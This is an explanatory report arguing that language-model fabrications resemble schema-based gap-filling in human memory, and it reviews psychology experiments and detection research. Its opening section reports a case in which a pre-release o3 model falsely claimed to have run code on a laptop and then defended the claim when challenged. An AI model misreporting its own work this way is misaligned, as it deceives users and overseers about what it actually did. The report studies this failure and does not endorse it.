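# Hallucinations as script completion, and whether regularity can detect them

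## What is a fabricated narrative, and what is a script?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Researchers call a model's false or unsupported statements hallucinations. One kind is fabrication, in which the model states as fact something that neither its sources nor the facts support, such as a birthplace, a court case, a scientific reference or an account of its own work. A fabricated narrative is a fabrication with several parts that form a coherent account, such as a life story or a report of a test. One explanation for these narratives, drawn from the psychology of memory, is that the model has learned how accounts of a given type usually go and, where it lacks a particular fact, writes the sort of thing that usually appears there.

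### A laptop that never existed

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a stretch of working before it answers. The version that Transluce tested had no tool for running code: it could write a program but had no means of executing one. In one conversation it nevertheless answered that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and had then copied the numbers into its reply. It also listed the machine's specifications. There was no machine. Transluce found 71 transcripts in which the model made a claim of this sort, so the answer was not a freak. The lab also reported that o3, when users challenged its inventions, often went on to justify them. (The o3 that reached the public was better equipped. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025)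 lists Python among its tools, so that model really could run code, though still not on a laptop of its own.)

The answer is believable largely because of its form. A programmer reporting how code performed normally says they ran it, names the computer, its processor and its memory, and gives the figures. Readers want those details because the same code runs faster on a better computer. The o3 answer included them, and it read as a competent benchmark report.

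However, "2021 MacBook Pro", the values in the specification and the numbers that o3 had supposedly copied across did not come from any real event. They are what a reader would expect at those points in a real programmer's report, and a 2021 MacBook Pro is a very ordinary laptop for a programmer.

The phrase "outside of ChatGPT" fits this division badly, because programmers do not write that they ran something "outside of ChatGPT". The phrase reconciles the report with the fact that the conversation offered no way to run code, so o3 was adapting a stock form to its circumstances, not just reciting it. Any explanation based on stock forms has to account for that.

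### Schemas, scripts and slots

In psychology, a schema is a person's organised general knowledge of a kind of thing or situation, which they use to interpret a particular case or reconstruct it later. Frederic Bartlett brought the idea into the study of memory in 1932. It later reached artificial intelligence, where Minsky (1974) credited Bartlett in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* and proposed a structure he called a frame. A frame represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its top levels are fixed and contain whatever is always true of the situation. Its lower levels have slots that must be filled with particular details, and each slot can have conditions on what may fill it, such as that it must be a person or an object of sufficient value.

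Minsky's slots normally come filled with "default" assignments, so a frame may hold "a great many details whose supposition is not specifically warranted by the situation". For example, someone who hears about a birthday party may assume there is a cake before anyone mentions one. Minsky attached these defaults loosely so that better information could easily displace them. On the script account, a fabrication, called default filler below, is a default that nothing displaced and that the model wrote in the same tone as everything else.

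A script is a schema for a sequence of events. The computer scientist Roger Schank (1975), in *Using Knowledge to Understand*, defined it as a structure made up of slots and requirements on what can fill them. His standing example was the restaurant script, which has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier) and four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Certain words, which Schank called headers, activate the script. "Diner" and "out to eat" will activate it in the right context, but a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant should not. Once the script is active, a reader supplies what the text leaves out. Given a story in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger and finds it tasteless, Schank's system would record that John sat down, although the story never mentions it. The story can also refer to "the waitress" without introducing her, because the script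 already includes a waitress. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), who studied scripts in psychology experiments, likewise described readers as filling in a general script's variables with the details of the story.

Schank added that the slots depend on one another. In the laptop example, naming the 2021 MacBook Pro in one slot leaves few plausible specifications for the others, since Apple sold that computer with only two processors, the M1 Pro and the M1 Max. A fabricated account can therefore be internally consistent, and even correct about the product, while describing events that never happened.

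Schank's scripts describe events, but much of what language models fabricate is better described by the conventions of a genre, the linguists' term for a type of text. The chapter *Genre in Linguistic Traditions* sets out John Swales's influential definition: a genre is a class of communicative events whose members share some set of purposes, and the purpose shapes the structure of the text and constrains its content and style. Swales divided genres into "moves". The introduction to a research article, for instance, typically establishes a territory, finds a niche in it, and then occupies the niche. Texts belong to a genre by degrees, through family resemblance, so obituaries or benchmark reports need not all have the same parts in the same order. A genre script is the usual sequence of moves, together with the slots that each move opens. The o3 answer drew on both event scripts and genre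 scripts, since it told a sequence of events (run the code, copy the numbers) in the form of a technical report.

The definition doesn't specify how many fillers a slot has. Some slots have one filler that fits far better than any other, while others, such as the day and month of a birth, have hundreds that fit about equally well. Under the script account, a fabrication can therefore be the same every time the question is asked, or different each time.

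### How a model arrives at a particular word

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model learns both facts and how to write in different genres this way. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant through examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on their written reasoning, so the habit of claiming to have run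 code may not come from pretraining alone.

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, which is called sampling. Suppose that after the words "I ran this on a" the model gives "MacBook" a probability of 0.8 and "ThinkPad" 0.2. Over many runs, about four answers in five will name the MacBook. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities, with lower values favoring the likeliest token and higher values making the probabilities more even. At temperature 1 they are unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "MacBook" rises to about 0.94, and at 2 it falls to about 0.67. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the likeliest token each time. The random seed, a number that starts off the computer's random choices, determines which token a given run draws.

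Token entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across the candidates for the next token. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. The example above gives 0.72 bits. An even split between the two laptops would give one bit, and certainty would give zero. Low entropy is not reliable evidence of knowledge. After "2021 MacBook", a model will put nearly all the probability on "Pro" or "Air", but this reflects how people write about Apple's products and isn't evidence that anyone ran any code.

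Token entropy also treats differences in wording as differences in fact. To avoid this, researchers use an entailment model, a classifier that takes two pieces of text and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "the code ran on a MacBook" implies "the code ran on a laptop", but not the reverse. Two answers mean the same thing when each implies the other. Semantic entropy, a detection method examined in later sections, uses this two-way test to group a model's sampled answers by meaning, then measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

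A fabrication detector gives each answer a score, with a high score meaning "probably false". Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Suppose three false answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two true answers score 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a false answer with a true one, and the false answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

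### The trouble with "confabulation"

Many people who write about invented output dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model perceives something. The most popular replacement is "confabulation", which has come to mean several incompatible things.

In medicine, a confabulation is a false memory that a patient produces with no intention to deceive. The clinical trial report *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* adds that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. In *Stranger than Fiction*, the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, whose memory suffered after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry knows that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he could have four children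 after four months, he says that they are adopted, which is also false. He invents the second answer to protect the first, and o3 did something similar when users pressed it. The likeness is only in behaviour, because Henry sincerely believes what he tells the doctor and no transcript could establish that o3 believes what it tells users.

Clinicians and philosophers also disagree over whether a confabulation has to be false, as several older definitions require. Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding, because a person with no access to the evidence may say something true by accident. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* also argues that the same process can produce a true representation or a false one. A default filler is sometimes true by accident too, as when a model with no information about a French chemist correctly writes "born in Paris." Studies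 of detectors mostly mark answers as true or false, so they count these lucky guesses as correct, even though the model produces them the same way it produces fabrications.

In AI, the most influential definition comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly names KRAS G12D. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Other work has adopted this definition, including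 *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), which treats "fabrication" as a synonym in short question-answering.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define confabulation by persistence instead. They ask the model a question in many equivalent wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any of these produces the correct answer, the original error was a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, it was a confabulation. The sotorasib error is not a confabulation by that test, because the model gives the right answer on some runs. Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers, so the conflicting definitions don't come from rival groups.

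The two definitions are not simple opposites, however. A model that gives a different wrong birthplace every time is confabulating on either one.

| What the model does when asked repeatedly | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Term used below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Varying fabrication |
| Always wrong, with changing content | Confabulation | Confabulation | Varying fabrication |
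| Always wrong, with the same content | Consistent error, set apart | Confabulation | Stable fabrication |

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, mean something different: "a narrative impulse to schematize the information at hand into self-consistent stories", even when the information is insufficient. They see this as a potentially useful capacity, similar to human storytelling. This sense is the closest to the script account, but it concerns how a false answer arises and leaves open whether the answer would change if the question were asked again.

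Because of this muddle, this report uses "confabulation" only when naming who uses the term. Otherwise it uses "fabrication", which 40.46% of researchers in an earlier survey preferred, according to Kim and colleagues. The word does not imply an intent to deceive here, as it does in ordinary English. A varying fabrication is a false answer whose content changes from sample to sample, and a stable fabrication is one whose content is the same in most or all samples.

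Consistency is how closely repeated answers to the same prompt agree. Regularity is how closely an output resembles outputs for other prompts of the same genre. If o3 named a different laptop each time someone repeated the question, but always in the same style of report, its answers would be regular but not consistent.

Do fabrications really follow scripts, or is the laptop just an appealing example? If they do, does that help anyone detect them? It might, if stock content is a recognizable sign of fabrication. But the leading detection methods look for answers that change when a question is repeated, and a slot with one strong default may produce the same false answer every time.

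## How do people fill gaps in memory from schemas?

Frederic Bartlett began his experiments at Cambridge in 1913 by studying perception, and later turned to memory. He showed people pictures for between a fifteenth and a quarter of a second and asked what they had seen. One picture included a gate with a nearly illegible notice beside it. Wagoner, in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, reports that 80% of Bartlett's subjects read the notice as a warning to trespassers. Others saw quite different letters but reported a similar message, such as "keep off the grass". Bartlett also showed 36 people a series of inkblots, and their answers varied widely. One person saw a camel in a blot where others saw an octopus or a baby in a cot. In both tasks, viewers filled gaps from what they already knew. Their answers varied more for the inkblots because an inkblot suggests nothing in particular,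 whereas notices beside gates nearly all carry the same message.

### "The War of the Ghosts"

Bartlett used a Native American folk tale for his best-known work on memory. He was interested in what happens to stories and designs when they pass into a foreign culture, and wanted material that Cambridge readers would find hard to fit into anything they knew. In the tale, two young men from Egulac go down to the river to hunt seals. Warriors in a canoe ask them to come and fight. One young man refuses because his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes, hears the warriors say that he has been hit, feels nothing, and concludes that they are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

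Bartlett used the story in two procedures. In repeated reproduction, one person writes the story out from memory several times, at increasing intervals. In serial reproduction, the first person's version goes to a second person, who reads it and writes it out from memory for a third, and so on.

DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reprints a version that one of Bartlett's subjects produced after 20 hours. The canoe has become a boat, and the reluctant young man declines "on the ground of family ties", an excuse an Englishman of the period might have given. Someone cries out in the battle that the enemy are ghosts. This version keeps the black thing that comes out of the hero's mouth but loses the story's oddest fact, that he has been travelling with ghosts.

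*Memory Distortions* (Van Selst, 2013), a set of lecture notes, divides such changes into levelling, assimilation and sharpening. Levelling is loss of detail, such as forgetting the place name Kalama. Assimilation makes a detail more familiar, as when the seal hunt becomes a fishing trip. Sharpening adds something that the story only implied, such as the arrow that struck the young man. Sharpening is closest to the default filler described in the previous section, since the reader supplies the usual content of a slot that the story left empty.

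A different experiment by Bartlett, which Wagoner also describes, gives some evidence that people fill gaps from general knowledge more often than they mix up things they saw. Twenty people looked at pictures of five military men for ten seconds each and later answered questions, some of which suggested details that the face did not have. They brought in details from outside the series about twice as often as they moved details from one face to another. The outside details included cap badges, which were familiar to everyone during the First World War.

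Bartlett mostly reported examples and impressions. For decades nobody managed to replicate his results with repeated reproduction, and some researchers concluded that nobody could. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely. Their subjects studied the story and wrote it out after 15 minutes and again after a week. Those the researchers could still find wrote it out once more after six months. People forgot more of the story over time, and distortions made up a growing share of what they still wrote. At the long delays they also added statements that had no counterpart in the original.

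Wheeler and Roediger, in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, found that the time between tests was the main reason Bartlett saw recall fall over repeated tests while other researchers saw it rise. When the intervals are short, people often remember more on later attempts. So retelling does not damage recall unless people also have time to forget the original.

### Actions nobody read and books nobody saw

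A strange folk tale can show that people alter stories, but it is a poor way to measure what a script adds, because nobody knows in advance which script a Cambridge reader will apply to it. Routine events make this easier to measure. In 1977, Schank and Robert Abelson published a fuller restaurant script that included entry conditions (the customer is hungry and has money) and results (the customer has less money and is no longer hungry). They wrote it from their own knowledge of restaurants. Bower and colleagues tested whether other people had a similar script.

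The researchers first asked students for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but the students wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. When the researchers instead asked for a plain list of what people generally do, the answers were very similar. Thirty-three Stanford students wrote restaurant lists containing 730 actions in total, and only four were mentioned by just one student. The most common were sitting down, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving.

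After establishing the scripts, Bower and colleagues gave 18 students a booklet of 18 short stories. In one of them, John feels bad, decides to see the doctor, checks in with the receptionist, looks through some magazines, undresses when the nurse asks, gets some pills and goes home. The story doesn't mention him entering the surgery or the nurse taking his blood pressure. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down as much of each story as they could remember. When a story was the only one of its type in the booklet, they recalled an average of 3.03 actions from the story and 0.80 that were in the script but not the story. These additions made up 19% of all the actions they recalled.

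Reading similar stories increased the share of additions. It rose to 31% among students who had read about both John at the doctor and Bill at the dentist, and was 28% among those who had also read about Harry at the chiropractor. Bower and colleagues could not explain why it stopped rising.

They then ran a recognition test on 45 other students, who rated sentences from 1 ("very sure I did not read this sentence") to 7 ("very sure I did read it"). The average ratings were:

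| Stories read from the same script | Actions in the story | Script actions not in the story | Other false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
| Three | 5.59 | 4.81 | 1.86 |

The false statements in the last column typically gave an action to the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. They were fairly plausible, but students rejected them with some confidence. Students found it much harder to reject actions that fitted the script.

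Bower and colleagues explained this with their partial copy model. Reading about John leaves a record of the particular sentences and also activates the reader's general script for visiting a health professional. The actions the story mentions become highly active, while the remaining actions and the script as a whole become weakly active. To judge a test sentence, the reader first looks for it in the record of John's visit, and a match produces a quick, confident yes. Without a match, the reader checks the script. If the sentence corresponds to nothing in the script, the answer is a confident no. If it corresponds to a highly active item, the reader concludes that the sentence was probably in the story but has been forgotten.

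This also explains why details from Bill's visit to the dentist get into John's story. Bill's visit activates entries in the same general script, and the reader can't tell which patient activated them. The researchers considered a simpler model in which the reader stores a separate, fully completed script for every story, but it didn't naturally explain this mixing. Schank was moving in a similar direction. According to McKoon, Ratcliff and Seifert, he argued in 1982 that the first scripts had been too specific to allow generalisation, and he proposed that people assemble scripts from scenes as needed. On either view, an invented detail may come from another case of the same type rather than being a pure average of everything the person knows.

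People make the same sort of error when they recall the objects in a room. In a 1981 experiment by William Brewer and James Treyens, which Van Selst describes, 30 students spent 35 seconds in an office and then, in another room, unexpectedly had to list its contents. Nine of them listed books, although the researchers had made sure there were none. The other 21 did not mention books, even though books are a very likely guess for an academic's office.

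The wording of a question can also select the schema. Van Selst describes a 1974 experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and then asked them to estimate the cars' speed. Some heard that the cars had "smashed" into each other, which suggests the sort of accident that leaves broken glass, and others heard that they had "hit" each other. A week later, the researchers asked whether there had been any broken glass. There had been none, but 16 of the 50 people who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

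### The word that was never on the list

The most widely used test of false memory, the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure, uses word lists rather than stories. James Deese published the original version in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. People study a list such as *bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, snooze, blanket, doze*, in which every word is an associate of "sleep", but "sleep" itself does not appear. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, with lists of 12 words, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time and recognised it with high confidence on a later test. In their second experiment, with a larger set of lists, people recalled it 55% of the time.

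Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) point out that immediately after the list, people produce the missing word about as often as words that appeared in the middle of it. On delayed tests, they tend to produce the missing word more often than the real ones. Seamon, Luo and colleagues caution in *Are false memories more difficult to forget than accurate memories?* that earlier results on the persistence of false memories were clear for recall but inconsistent for recognition.

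Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, argued that these memories might be closer to guesses. A person who notices that the list is about sleep may relax their standard for any word that fits, and say yes to "sleep" on much weaker evidence than they would want for an unrelated word like "bracelet". In a reply two years later, Gallo, Roediger and McDermott warned people about the trick after they had studied the lists but before the test. Anyone deliberately relaxing their standard could have tightened it then, but the warning made little difference. This is evidence against a deliberate strategy, but people may still relax their standard automatically.

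The lists also support scripts less directly than the doctor and restaurant stories do. "Sleep" fills no slot in a sequence of events, and simple association between words might be enough to bring it to mind. What the procedure does show very clearly is agreement in error. Given the same list, different people invent the same word, because one word fits far better than any other. (Researchers have since given such lists to language models as well.)

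### Memory as a weighted average

Bayesian models add a prediction of how much a person will rely on the schema in a given case, at least for memories that can be expressed as a number. They combine what the person expected beforehand, called the prior, with the evidence the person has now. That evidence is the memory trace, which is what remains of the original experience, and it is noisy.

Suppose someone saw a fish yesterday and wants to recall its length. They know that fish of this kind average 10 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 2, and their trace of this one says 16. If both the prior and the noise follow bell curves, the best estimate is the length that lies as close as possible to both the trace and the prior mean, with each squared distance divided by the corresponding variance. The solution is a weighted average:

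estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + trace noise variance)

With a noise standard deviation of 2, both variances are 4, so w is 4/8, or 0.5, and the estimate is 13. With a noise standard deviation of 6, the noise variance is 36, so w falls to 4/40, or 0.1, and the estimate is 10.6. The person still has a trace of 16, but it is so unreliable that it gets little weight. If the trace is gone, w is zero and the estimate is the prior mean, which is the numerical equivalent of a default filler.

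The width of the prior matters as much as the noise, so a strong expectation can override a reasonably good memory. If the noise stays at 2 but the standard deviation for fish of this kind is only 0.5, w is about 0.06 and the estimate is about 10.4.

Pernille Hemmer and Mark Steyvers tested the account in 2009 by showing people pictures of fruit and vegetables at various sizes and asking them to reproduce the sizes from memory. The remembered sizes shifted towards the object's usual size if it was familiar, and towards the usual size for its category if it was not. This resembles a hierarchy of schemas in which a person uses the most specific one available.

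The formula also explains why retellings drift towards what people expect. Suppose the person with the noise of 2 draws the fish at 13 centimetres, and someone else with the same expectations studies that drawing and reproduces it later. On average, the second person will draw 11.5, the next 10.75 and the one after that about 10.4. Each step multiplies the remaining distance from the prior mean by w, and because w is less than one, the distance shrinks towards zero. The prior affects every reproduction, but only the first person saw the original fish. The same drift occurs when one person repeatedly recalls their own last version.

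Jing Xu and Thomas Griffiths worked out the general result in 2010 and tested it on chains of people. They also used fish, but first trained participants on fish of particular widths, so they knew the prior without having to guess it from the answers. The chains moved towards the widths that people had learned to expect. Xu and Griffiths assumed that each person draws an answer at random, in proportion to how probable it seems, rather than always giving the single best estimate. On that assumption, the answers never settle on exactly 10 but end up spread out in the same way as people's expectations, here with a standard deviation of 2. If everyone had expected nearly identical fish, the answers would have been nearly identical too. In both cases the chain has lost every trace of the original, so how much the answers vary depends only on the range of widths people expected.

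People recall word lists in a broadly similar way. *Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared passing a list from person to person (serial reproduction) with having one person recall it several times (repeated reproduction). As a list passed along a chain, people lost some of its words, and related words that had not been on it made up a growing share of what they recalled. By the final attempt, the chains were less accurate than the individuals.

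The account is harder to apply to stories than to lengths, because nobody has a simple measure of how much "canoe" differs from "boat". For most real memories, researchers also can't observe the noise or the prior separately, so they may be tempted to choose whatever values fit the errors. Xu and Griffiths avoided this problem by teaching participants the prior, but researchers can't do the same with a reader's lifelong knowledge of restaurants.

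### How much of memory comes from the schema?

In their 1983 review *Is Memory Schematic?*, Joseph Alba and Lynn Hasher concluded that people store far more detail than schema theories implied, including exact wording and facts irrelevant to the gist. They also concluded that distortion is much less common than its fame suggests. Textbooks often cite Bartlett for the view that memory is always unreliable, but the script experiments partly support Alba and Hasher. In the recall test of Bower and colleagues, students produced roughly two to four times as many real actions as invented ones.

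Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, make a related complaint and extend it to Bartlett himself, who wrote in 1932 that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". They think his data did not justify this claim. He had picked an exotic ghost story because he expected it to change, and he also recorded impressive feats of memory. One woman still remembered two names from the story a decade after he first tested her. Bartlett had only just become Cambridge's first professor of psychology, and Ost and Costall suggest that he may have overstated his case because he still had a reputation to make.

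In their reading of the theory, a schema preserves material that fits it and transforms material that does not, so the same mechanism can produce both accurate recall and distortion. Someone with a detailed schema can retain fine distinctions that a novice would lose. The Bayesian formula supports much the same answer to Alba and Hasher. With a good trace, w is close to one and the schema has little influence. People tested soon after an event, on material they attended to, should mostly be right, and the schema should have more influence as the trace decays. Bergman and Roediger found that distortions increased with delay, as this predicts.

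Memory for odd details is harder to explain with schemas, because people often remember what doesn't fit a schema better than what does. In another experiment by Bower and colleagues, 24 students read stories in which something interrupted the routine, such as a menu in a language the diner can't read or a waiter who spills the soup. The stories also contained irrelevant remarks, such as a mention of the waitress's red hair. The students recalled 53% of the interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant remarks. Lew and Howe cite a large literature on stories, rooms and descriptions of people in which items that don't belong to the schema are more memorable and less prone to false recollection.

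Graesser, Gordon and Sawyer (1979), in *Recognition memory for typical and atypical actions in scripted activities*, proposed that memory of a restaurant visit consists of a pointer to the general restaurant script plus a separate tag for each action the script would not have predicted. An ordinary evening therefore takes little storage. This also explains both results. The spilled soup has its own tag, but someone trying to remember whether John looked at the menu has only the script to consult, and the script includes a menu whether he looked or not. In the formula, surprise reduces noise by attracting attention. At a noise standard deviation of 1, the remembered length of the fish is 14.8 centimetres, close to the 16 in the trace.

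The office experiment does not fit this pattern neatly. Van Selst says that the students tended to forget a skull and a tennis racket, which are unusual objects for an office. Perhaps they forgot them because neither object interfered with what they were trying to do, which makes the objects more like the red hair than the soup. The red hair example is also a reason not to assume that people remember many random details from real experience, since they remember problems best.

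### Can listeners tell an account built from a script?

A witness to a real robbery can draw on tags as well as the script, while someone inventing a robbery has only the script and whatever they can borrow from other events. If that is right, invented testimony should contain few complications or peculiar details, and psychologists have tried to use this for decades. The best-known method is criteria-based content analysis (CBCA), which developed out of German forensic work on children's testimony about sexual abuse. A trained assessor scores a transcript on 19 criteria, including unexpected complications, unusual details, superfluous details, spontaneous corrections and admitted gaps in memory. Each criterion that is present counts in favour of the account.

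Aldert Vrij and colleagues also count "common knowledge details", which anyone could supply from stereotyped knowledge of the event. If someone claims to have visited Paris, seeing the Mona Lisa in the Louvre is a common knowledge detail, while having to change hotel rooms because the air conditioning broke down is a complication.

In 2016, Verena Oberlader and colleagues pooled 55 studies of CBCA and a related method. They found that true accounts scored higher than invented ones by 1.03 standard deviations on average, with large differences between studies. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77, or about 70% correct judgements at the best cut-off when half of the accounts are true. Without such a method, people are right 54% of the time on average, only slightly better than chance, according to Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's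 2006 analysis of judgements by more than 24,000 people.

Script-like details alone distinguish liars from truth tellers less well. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Vrij and colleagues found that liars gave more common knowledge details than truth tellers, by 0.40 to 0.46 standard deviations, and that truth tellers gave more complications, by 0.51 to 0.62. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the AUROC is about 0.61 to 0.63 for common knowledge details and 0.64 to 0.67 for complications. Both signals are real but too weak to justify a conviction, and complications are slightly the stronger of the two.

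Liars leave out complications partly because they have no memory of the event to draw them from. They also keep their stories simple on purpose, because they must remember each extra complication, and an interviewer may check it. Only the first reason has to do with filling gaps from a script. The studies mostly measure the two together, so the figures above probably overstate how well a listener could detect gap-filling by someone with no wish to deceive.

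CBCA also has no agreed cut-off for separating true accounts from false ones. Vrij and colleagues reported in 2002 that scores rose with age, social skill and coaching in the criteria, so a coached liar can score higher than an awkward child who is telling the truth. Researchers who study real cases seldom have independent evidence of what happened. They often rely on confessions or convictions, which a convincing statement may itself have helped to bring about. Timothy Luke argued in 2019 that small samples and selective publication have made cues to deception in general look stronger than they are.

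Familiarity with an event causes a different problem, because it makes an account of the event richer. In 2004, Kathy Pezdek and colleagues applied CBCA to the accounts of 114 children who had undergone medical procedures. All the children were describing real experiences, but those who had been through a traumatic procedure several times scored higher than those who had been through it once. A witness who knows robberies well, from whatever source, might therefore invent one with complications where a real account would have them.

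## How could a language model complete a script in place of a fact?

Under the script-completion hypothesis, the prompt selects a genre, the genre determines which slots the text will have, and a language model that lacks the specific fact for a slot fills it with whatever usually goes there, adjusted to fit the rest of the text. Suppose the model has to say where a certain chemist was born. It chooses a birthplace according to P(birthplace | this chemist) if it learned the answer in training, and according to P(birthplace | chemists like this one) if it didn't. Either way, it writes "was born in" and the name of a city.

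A script in this sense is a pattern in the probabilities that the model assigns to words, and need not be a template stored in the model. The hypothesis could be true of any model whose probabilities follow that pattern, however it computes them.

### A biography of someone who does not exist

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the Danish chemist Inger Falkbjerg, a name made up for this example. The words "biography" and "chemist" work like Schank's headers. They make the output likely to take the form of an encyclopedia entry on a scientist, with dates, a birthplace, an education, some academic posts and perhaps a prize. An obituary would have other slots, such as cause of death and surviving relatives.

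The model begins "Inger Falkbjerg (born". Encyclopedia entries usually give a date here, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to dates. Any day and month would be plausible for a chemist, but the year has to fit someone with a career to describe. Suppose the model writes 14 March 1951. A place comes next, and the word "Danish" narrows the choice. The model might give Copenhagen a probability of 0.6, Aarhus 0.2, and Odense and Aalborg 0.1 each. These probabilities come from what the model learned about Danes and Danish scientists in general, and contain no information about Falkbjerg herself.

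Once the model has written that a woman was born in Copenhagen in 1951, the probability of every later word depends on those details. The model becomes more likely to write that she studied at the University of Copenhagen, and more likely to date her doctorate to the late 1970s than to 1995. For Marie Curie, the same steps would produce a biography of much the same form, but her name would put almost all the probability on Warsaw as the birthplace.

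None of these steps checks whether Falkbjerg exists. Many chat models would decline to write about her, so the hypothesis explains at most what a model invents when it answers. It doesn't explain why a model answers instead of declining.

### Models can learn the slots before the people

Researchers can't easily tell what a commercial model learned about an obscure chemist, because its training data is enormous and usually secret. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on invented people. They adapted a dataset from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which had 100,000 such people, each with a six-sentence biography. Every sentence came from one of about 50 templates with a blank for the fact. The adapted version gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current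 home. No fact followed from the others, so a model could reliably name someone's university only if it had learned about that person.

Zucchet and colleagues then worked out how well a model could do if it knew how common each value was but nothing about any individual. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct word a low probability. For a model with no individual knowledge, the lowest possible average loss on a slot is the entropy of that slot's values. If 200 universities were equally common, it would be ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. (A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

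The models reached this level very early in training. They had learned which values belong in each slot and how often each one occurs, but could recall almost nothing about any particular person. They stayed at this level for a long time before they began to learn where each person had studied, and that time grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset. Early on, their predictions of a fact also depended less on the person's name than on the surrounding words, which showed what kind of fact came next.

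A model on this plateau can only complete scripts. It has learned the right kinds of filler and their proportions, but no facts. If a chemist appears only once in a large model's training data, the model may be in a similar position for that chemist, although experiments on small models and formulaic biographies can't establish this.

Another of their results fits the hypothesis less well. As soon as the models learned about individuals, they became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. A model that fell back on the usual values would have kept its predictions as spread out as before, but these models put too much probability on particular values. Perhaps an unfamiliar name partly resembles names from training, and the model fills in details from those people, much as Bower's readers moved details from Bill's visit to the dentist into John's visit to the doctor. If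 so, some fillers come from a few particular people rather than from the genre as a whole.

### From a kind of answer to an answer

If models fill slots, their internals may show the kind of answer before the answer itself. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, looked for signs of this in the base versions, without post-training, of three open model families: Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia. Their questions covered 39 types of relation, such as the original language of a film or the continent an island belongs to. They put an irrelevant statement before each question. For example, they told a model that Honda produces the Honda Civic and then had it complete "The original language of A Secret was". The added statement changed the model's answer from French to Japanese.

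Adding irrelevant sentences changed 38.3% of Llama-3's answers and 48.0% of Mistral's. Cheng and colleagues propose that the model derives a class from the question (a language), picks out a feature of the surrounding text (Japan, from Honda), and combines the two, which they call class-based generalisation. To test this, they examined 500 answers that the irrelevant sentence had pushed into a model's top three. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the sentence, and 71.0% did both. Because the sample included only answers that the irrelevant sentence brought in, the 71.0% does not estimate how many errors in general arise this way.

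A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert its internal state after any layer into scores for words, as though the model had to answer at that point. In the lower layers of the models studied, words for the class, such as "languages", scored higher than specific answers, which overtook them in later layers. In one Llama-3 example, "languages" was nearly always the top word from layer 16 to layer 23, followed by "English", and "Japanese" became the top word only at the end.

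The models also computed two answers in parallel, one from the question and one from the irrelevant sentence, and gave the stronger one. In 1,000 cases where the answer had come from the irrelevant sentence, Cheng and colleagues blocked that sentence's influence at two layers of Llama-3. The model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 of them.

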